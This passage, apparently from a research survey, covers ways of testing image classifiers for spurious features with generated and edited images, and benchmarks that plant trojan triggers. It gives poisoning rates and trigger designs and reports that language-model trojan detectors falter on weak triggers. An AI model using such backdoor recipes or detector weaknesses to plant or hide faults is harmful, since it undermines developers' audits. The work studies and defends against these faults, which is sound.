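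To separate the two conditions, they used textual inversion to give the generator a new word for ImageNet's kind of plate. The word is a vector that can be used in a prompt. Textual inversion leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the vector until prompts containing it help the generator reconstruct the class's training photographs as well as possible. Prompts with the new word then produce plates that look like ImageNet's.

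| Generated plates | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned word, no change | 90% |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75% |
| Learned word, empty | 6% |
| Ordinary word "plate", in the grass | 2% |

Grass lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, and an empty plate lowers it by 84. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause. One plate is a small sample, but this check does not rely on generated images.

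The plain prompt had uncovered the more important fault, which is that the classifier hardly recognises a plate without food, even though food isn't part of a plate. Images generated with the learned word include the food, so a developer who used only that word would have seen a mild problem with grass and missed the severe one. Copying the training distribution makes it easier to attribute an error to the requested change, but it also copies the spurious features, so it is worth generating images with both words.

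Vendrow and colleagues learned a prompt word for each ImageNet class and generated test pictures for 23 changes in background, weather, lighting, style and other conditions. They then removed pictures whose CLIP match to the class or the change was too weak. This filter removes wrong objects, but probably also correct objects that are hard to recognise, which makes the test easier, especially for a classifier built on CLIP.

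For each change, they measured the average fall in accuracy across many classifiers and how much accuracy under the change improves as accuracy on unchanged pictures improves. Putting the object in water lowers accuracy about as much as putting it under studio lighting. Classifiers that do better on unchanged pictures also tend to do better on the water pictures, but they gain much less under studio lighting. In general, these gains are larger for background changes than for lighting changes, so building a more accurate classifier may do little to reduce errors caused by lighting.

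### Editing the caption of a real photograph

Starting from a photograph avoids some of the generator's tendencies, because most of the picture is already fixed. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) captions a test photograph automatically and has a language model change one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (for instance, from photograph to sculpture). Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping as much of the original as possible. Filters remove caption edits that change the class name, as well as pictures that don't reflect the edit.

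The photographs came from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. In the control condition, the generator reproduced each photograph without edits. A second comparison replaced a random word in the caption.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Reproduced, no edit | Random word replaced | LANCE edits | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% | 5.8 points |
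| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% | 6.4 points |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% | 4.2 points |
| CLIP | 56.2% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 8.0 points |

The control shows that passing a photograph through the generator does not by itself lower the classifier's accuracy. It can't rule out damage from the editing, because edited pictures differ far more from real ones than reproduced pictures do.

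A more serious problem is that editing a picture can make its original label wrong. In a study with 15 people and 50 edited pictures, respondents found the original label still plausible for 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is as large as some of the falls in the table. If a classifier never gave the old label to these pictures and treated all the others as before, ResNet-50's accuracy would fall by 4.0 points and ConvNeXt's by 4.3. That would account for about two-thirds of ResNet-50's fall and all of ConvNeXt's, but CLIP's fall of 8.0 points is too large to explain in this way. These figures don't support Prabhu and colleagues' view that such failures are too rare to matter much.

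The individual findings are more useful than the averages. The ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers. Breed is a plausible spurious feature, since few training pictures would show schnauzers pulling a sled. Ordinary test photographs would be unlikely to reveal this dependence on breed. Changing the background had the largest effect on confidence in the true class, followed by changing the type of picture.

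The edits can also change the image in ways the caption doesn't specify. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered apparent race. A developer might therefore attribute an error to the lifeguard's job when the change in gender caused it. For the class "space bar", the language model replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar.

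### Keeping only the pictures that several models get wrong

A test set can look much harder if its makers discard the easy pictures. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated pictures pairing each of 113 object classes with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. These pictures were again too easy, since CLIP labelled about 94 per cent of them correctly, compared with 75 per cent of ImageNet's own photographs.

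Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. People then removed pictures that were of poor quality or did not show the named object, which left 4,835. A ResNet-101 scored 12.6 per cent on these pictures, compared with 67.7 per cent on ImageNet, and a large transformer scored 9.3 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent.

As with Spurious ImageNet, these scores are a poor guide to how often classifiers fail in general, because the pictures were selected based on the mistakes of four models. A model whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs would do about as well on the selected pictures as on the full pool, so the low scores mainly show that classifiers share many of their errors.

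Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested three models on the selected photographs, which provides evidence of how much the selection matters.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

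The real photographs were harder to classify than the generated ones after the same selection. This is fair evidence that generated failures transfer to new models as well as natural ones do, but it also means that selection alone can produce drops in accuracy this large.

The chat models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also had an easier task than CLIP. They chose between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely, so guessing would score 50 per cent. LLaVA's 49.7 per cent is therefore no better than guessing, whereas CLIP scored 21.9 per cent when choosing from a much longer list of classes.

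Other experiments confirm that different models share many errors. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, which differed only in its random starting weights, failed on 78 per cent of them, and networks first trained on the full ImageNet collection failed on 39 to 53 per cent. *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023) compared 40 models on real ImageNet photographs and found that the mistakes of any two overlapped by at least 40 per cent.

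Chegini and Feizi also start from real mistakes. ChatGPT lists unusual backgrounds for a class, and CLIP picks the one that best matches each misclassified photograph. Stable Diffusion then generates training pictures with that background. Retraining each model's last layer on these pictures raised accuracy on the difficult groups by about 21 per cent. The descriptions are less reliable than the improvement, because CLIP has to choose from the list. If a model misclassifies a photograph with an ordinary background for some other reason, CLIP will still assign it an unusual one.

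### Confirming spurious correlations in vision-language models

By 2025, researchers were using generated images to test explanations of models' mistakes on real photographs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began with GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures. GPT-4o proposed a misleading feature to explain 1,717 of these errors, and people accepted 194 of the explanations. For example, an umbrella on a sunny day might lead a model to say it is raining.

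For each explanation, they generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without, all showing scenes with the same correct answer. They kept the explanation if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 spurious correlations.

The comparison directly tests the suspected cause, but ten pictures per group is a small sample. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly with or without the feature, chance produces a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 11 per cent of the time. With three models whose errors are independent, at least one will show such a gap about 29 per cent of the time. Some of the 124 correlations are therefore probably false alarms. Repeating the test with ten new pictures per group would remove most of these false alarms.

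Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. On the original 124 photographs, the best models scored 37.9 per cent, slightly below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. As with ImageNet-D, selection partly explains these low scores, because GPT-4o had already answered every one of these questions incorrectly. Accuracy ranged from 23 to 51 per cent on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and from 64 to 85 per cent on random questions from the same sources.

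Prompting GPT-4o to look for misleading features first raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16 to 42 per cent. Training a small Qwen model on generated pictures of some of the correlations produced a larger gain, from 35 to 78 per cent on correlations absent from its training, but its general performance fell by 14 points. The model may have learned to rely too little on context that is usually helpful.

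All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. But vision is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple questions, and errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of their wrong answers.

### Training a model to find the failures

A program can learn which descriptions cause errors instead of working through a list of attributes. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one vision-language model to write questions that another answers wrongly. Their method searches over the text of the questions and uses 1,000 real photographs from the COCO collection, so flaws in generated images can't cause the errors.

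They use reinforcement learning, in which the questioner tries many questions and gradually produces more of the kind that earn a high reward. A third model judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right. The reward is

reward = a × novelty × valid × wrong − b × (1 − valid)

where "valid" and "wrong" are each 1 or 0, and a and b are fixed weights. Novelty is higher if the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and if few earlier successful questions began with the same words.

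The novelty terms greatly change what the failure rate means. The table shows results for a small Qwen model, with another copy as the questioner. The number of skills is an automatic count of the different abilities the questions require.

| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of opening words | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Trained without novelty | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
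| Trained with novelty of meaning only | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Trained with both kinds of novelty | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

Without the novelty terms, the questioner repeated a few types of question that caused errors, such as those beginning "How many". This version produced the highest failure rate but tested the fewest skills, so a developer who compared methods only by failure rate would choose the least informative one.

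The judgements of which answers were wrong are also uncertain. For these figures they came from a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, and people agreed with them on 75 per cent of a sample of 1,200. The questions become more convoluted as training continues (one is about a traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign), so people may also find some of the disputed questions hard to answer.

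A failure rate of this kind depends on the questioner as much as on the model under test. With a questioner of 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the failure rate of the same 8-billion-parameter model rose from 29 to 39 per cent. A fair comparison of two models would require giving each a questioner of the same size, trained for the same time, and then testing each model on the questions the other had failed.

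## Testing the methods on classifiers with planted faults

Real photographs can confirm a fault that a method has found, but they can't show how many faults the method missed. For example, nobody knows how many spurious features are missing from the lists compiled for ImageNet classifiers by Neuhaus and colleagues and by Singla and Feizi.

To measure what a method misses, researchers can plant a fault in a classifier and check whether the method finds it. Cohen and colleagues made a smile classifier depend on eyebrows, and Metzen and colleagues made CLIP mistake certain cars for trucks, but both groups were testing their own method. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tried 25 methods on planted faults of the same kind.

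### Twelve triggers in one network

The faults are trojans, in which a trigger in the picture makes the network predict an unrelated class. Casper and colleagues planted them in a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training images, then trained the network for two more passes through the full set.

| Type of trigger | How they planted it | Trigger → predicted class | How often it works |
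|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture onto 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star → orangutan; strawberry → goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Repainted 1 in 3,000 images by style transfer and changed the label | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans → ruler; wood grain → capuchin monkey | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Changed only the label of 1 in 1,500 images, which already contained the object | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

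Four of the patch and style triggers work only on pictures of one class. The green star, for instance, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should have no effect on other objects. To teach the network this, for every wallet picture they altered, the researchers also added a star to a picture of something else and left its label unchanged.

Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 2.9 percentage points. A developer who didn't know the original score would probably notice nothing.

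### Saliency maps that already have the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 methods of making saliency maps. They used 100 images that already contained a patch trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. They scored each map by its correlation with the true position of the patch. For comparison, they also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

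Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Five were slightly better on average, but only occlusion was consistently better. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes, similar to the removal test that exposed the red cylinder in CLEVR.

The score slightly understates how useful a map can be, because a map that marked only the smiley's eyes and mouth would correlate poorly with the whole square but still show a person where to look. But to make the map, a user needs a picture of a smiley on which the network fails.

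### What people recognised in the generated images

The other nine methods generate images without needing a picture that contains the trigger. Four of them are feature visualisation methods, which optimise either the predicted class's score or ten neurons in the layer before it. They build the image either from waves (the Fourier version) or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (the CPPN version).

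TABOR and adversarial patches instead optimise a pattern of pixels that changes the prediction when placed on other pictures. Robust feature-level adversaries create the patch with an image generator, which makes it look more like a real object. Casper and colleagues added two variants. One retrains the generator so that it produces many effective patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 real pictures for those whose features in the classifier resemble those of the synthetic patches, then keeps the ten that are most effective at causing the error.

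For each method, they showed ten images per trigger to a different group of 100 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
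| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
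| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Images from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The methods failed to reveal the style triggers. The highest score for any of them was 45 per cent, for jellybeans with TABOR, and that may be an accident. TABOR's images look like random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise resembled jellybeans more than it resembled the wrong options.

Every patch and object trigger was easier. For each one, at least 69 per cent of people chose the right answer when shown images from one or more of the methods. But it was hard to predict which method would work. With the original robust feature-level adversaries, 98 per cent of people recognised the fork, but only 1 per cent did with the retrained generator. The retrained generator worked better for the strawberry, which 69 per cent of people recognised, compared with 10 per cent for the original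 method.

Choosing the best method for each trigger would give an average of 72 per cent, but an auditor can't do that without knowing the answer. The people who saw all the images scored 49 per cent, hardly better than the 47 per cent for the best single method. The misleading images seem to have cancelled out much of the benefit of the good ones.

Twelve triggers are also too few to rank the leading methods. Robust feature-level adversaries beat the best feature visualisation by 10 percentage points, but the gap varies so much between triggers that its standard error is about 10 points.

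The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. People chose the cue from a list, whereas an auditor would have to name it unaided. The methods were also applied to a class known to have a planted fault, but an auditor of an ImageNet network would have to inspect 1,000 classes. Replacing the people with CLIP would reduce the human work, but CLIP's average confidence in the right option did not exceed 21 per cent for any method.

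### The 2024 competition

The benchmark's makers then offered a $4,000 prize for beating 49 per cent, according to the contest's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The contest was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries, one of which set a new record. It fine-tuned an image generator to make the patches, as one of the earlier methods had, and also used differences between the predictions of the altered network and an unaltered one.

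The runner-up, FEUD, optimises a patch, describes it in words and has a diffusion model redraw it more realistically. Its results for each trigger appear in the final report of a US intelligence research programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). FEUD averaged 45 per cent, so only the winner beat the old record. It scored 59 per cent on patches, 63 per cent on objects and 12.5 per cent on styles, the same as guessing.

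FEUD's failures suggest why styles are so difficult. For the jaguar style, which makes the network predict a breed of dog, FEUD described a dog standing in grass. For elephant skin, which produces "ice cream", it described a plate of food. The optimisation probably found ordinary features of the predicted class instead of the planted style, and the diffusion model then turned those features into convincing pictures.

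A second challenge was to name four secret object triggers using any method. This was a stricter test because there was no list of options.

| Secret trigger → predicted class | Correct guesses, out of five entries |
|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 5 |
| Carrot → drum | 3 |
| Chair → coho salmon | 4 |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 3 |

Two entries, the record-setting image generator and TextCAVs, found all four. Instead of making images, TextCAVs ranks a long list of words by how much more sensitive the altered network is to each concept than an ordinary ImageNet network is.

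Both of these entries therefore relied on a clean network for comparison. That is a reasonable way to look for sabotage, but it would not help find a fault such as the bird feeder, because ordinary ImageNet networks share that fault and it would largely cancel out.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Everyone in the competition knew that the network had a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened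 less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

None of the tested methods generates images. Besides saliency maps, they included TCAV, which measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept chosen by the user, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The table shows how closely the saliency maps for images with a tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. A perfect match scores 1.

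| Saliency method | Bone age, faulty classifier | Bone age, normal classifier | Dogs, faulty classifier | Dogs, normal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The saliency maps highlighted the tag for the faulty classifiers, but they also highlighted it for the normal ones, which did not use it. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal classifier than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the tag.

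The maps were even less useful to a user when the images had no tag. For three of the four methods, the bone-age maps from the faulty and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. But a user with only one classifier could not see this difference, and nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag. Comparing two normal classifiers would show whether their maps differ this much even without the fault.

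TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user thought to test for them, but not the blur. Blur and painted styles affect large areas of the picture and have no outline, which may be why they are hard to find.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

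| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people more cautious, lowering the classifier's rating from 4 to 3. People shown the influential training images gave both classifiers the same rating.

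*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task.

### Generated images compared with photographs

Researchers have also tested feature visualisations on ordinary networks by asking whether the images help people predict what a given part of the network responds to. Experimenters can easily check these predictions by measuring the response directly.

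*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw either photographs or optimised images that strongly activate one feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With optimised images they were right 82 ± 4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs they were more accurate, faster and more confident. This held for both experts and lay people, and in most layers of the network.

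The task was fairly easy because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, one of the two new photographs had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Accuracy would probably be lower for two photographs picked at random. They also suggest that the unusual way their network processed optimised images may explain why photographs did better.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a task closer to finding a cause. Crowd workers and experts saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and had to say which square would change a unit's activity more. Feature visualisations gave them no substantial advantage over simpler aids.

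These results favour photographs when the dataset contains the cue. They don't show that photographs would reveal a planted smiley, because no ordinary dataset contains the smiley patch. This limitation is Casper and colleagues' main argument for generating images.

The argument is weaker for the object triggers. If about 1 in 1,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images contains a fork, there are about 33 such images, and the altered network should label about ten of them "cicada". A developer who looked through the images wrongly labelled "cicada" might well notice the forks. None of the nine methods was this simple, and this check would have been a useful baseline.

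### How planted faults differ from learned ones

A planted fault is likely to be stronger than one learned from ordinary data. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the 850 or so relabelled fork pictures made up roughly 40 per cent of the images labelled "cicada". A feeder is clearly visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird images, and those images show a hummingbird too. The training data therefore linked a fork alone to "cicada" much more strongly than it linked a feeder alone to "hummingbird".

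The planted faults are also easier for a person to notice. A smiley in a visualisation of "bullfrog" is obviously out of place, while flowers in a visualisation of "bee" look normal.

There is some direct evidence on how a fault's strength affects its detection, but it comes from language models. Reese and colleagues describe four detectors that perfectly separated altered models from clean ones when every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely and was roughly chance at worst. In a different task, answering questions about a text, weaker triggers typically lowered the detectors' AUC by less than 0.05. So a method that finds strong faults may miss weak ones, and a benchmark should include both.

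In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 130 models with planted faults whose strength can be adjusted. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers the detector's score by a chosen amount.

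The method tested on these classifiers is an agent, a language model that runs its own experiments. It proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, and writes a description of the fault. Then it generates new images with and without the attribute, and starts again if the classifier's scores for the two groups don't differ enough. It usually stopped after two to four rounds. Its descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better than simpler methods' descriptions did, but they predicted less well for weak dependencies than for strong ones.

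It also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as a detector that responds to aprons only when men wear them. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors about common biases hinder it here. These priors probably also help it find familiar faults, so its results on those may overstate how well it would find surprising ones.

Ten further models depended on two attributes. Five of them needed both, for instance a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent identified both attributes for four of these models. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent identified both for only one model, probably because it stopped after finding the first attribute. The hummingbird classifier is closer to this second kind, since a bird or a feeder can be enough for it.

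Even this benchmark contains only faults that have a name, because the second network usually works from a written description of the attribute. It would not include a learned dependence on some mixture of colour, blur and layout.

Casper and colleagues accept much of this criticism, writing that strong associations may make trojans much easier to find than real faults. In the competition report, they defend this kind of benchmark as "a basic sanity check". They also argue that the object triggers are fairly realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food. Reese and colleagues add some support, reporting that networks often learn exploitable shortcuts, which they call natural trojans, from ordinary training data.

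The defence is sound when a method fails. If people can't recognise a smiley that works 96 per cent of the time, there is little reason to expect the same method to reveal a weaker cue of the same kind. A good score is less informative, particularly because every question concerned a planted fault, so a method that made people suspicious of every class would lose no points. Adding clean classifiers, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would reveal such false alarms.

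Methods can also be tested on known faults that arose in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues did this with SNAFUE on an unaltered ResNet-18. They collected nine published cases in which pasting one real picture onto another makes an ImageNet network predict a chosen wrong class. SNAFUE found pictures that worked in all nine cases, and in most cases they resembled the pictures from the original studies. It also found new faults. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope can make the network predict "carton". The nine cases are probably among the easier faults to find, since earlier researchers found them with related tools.
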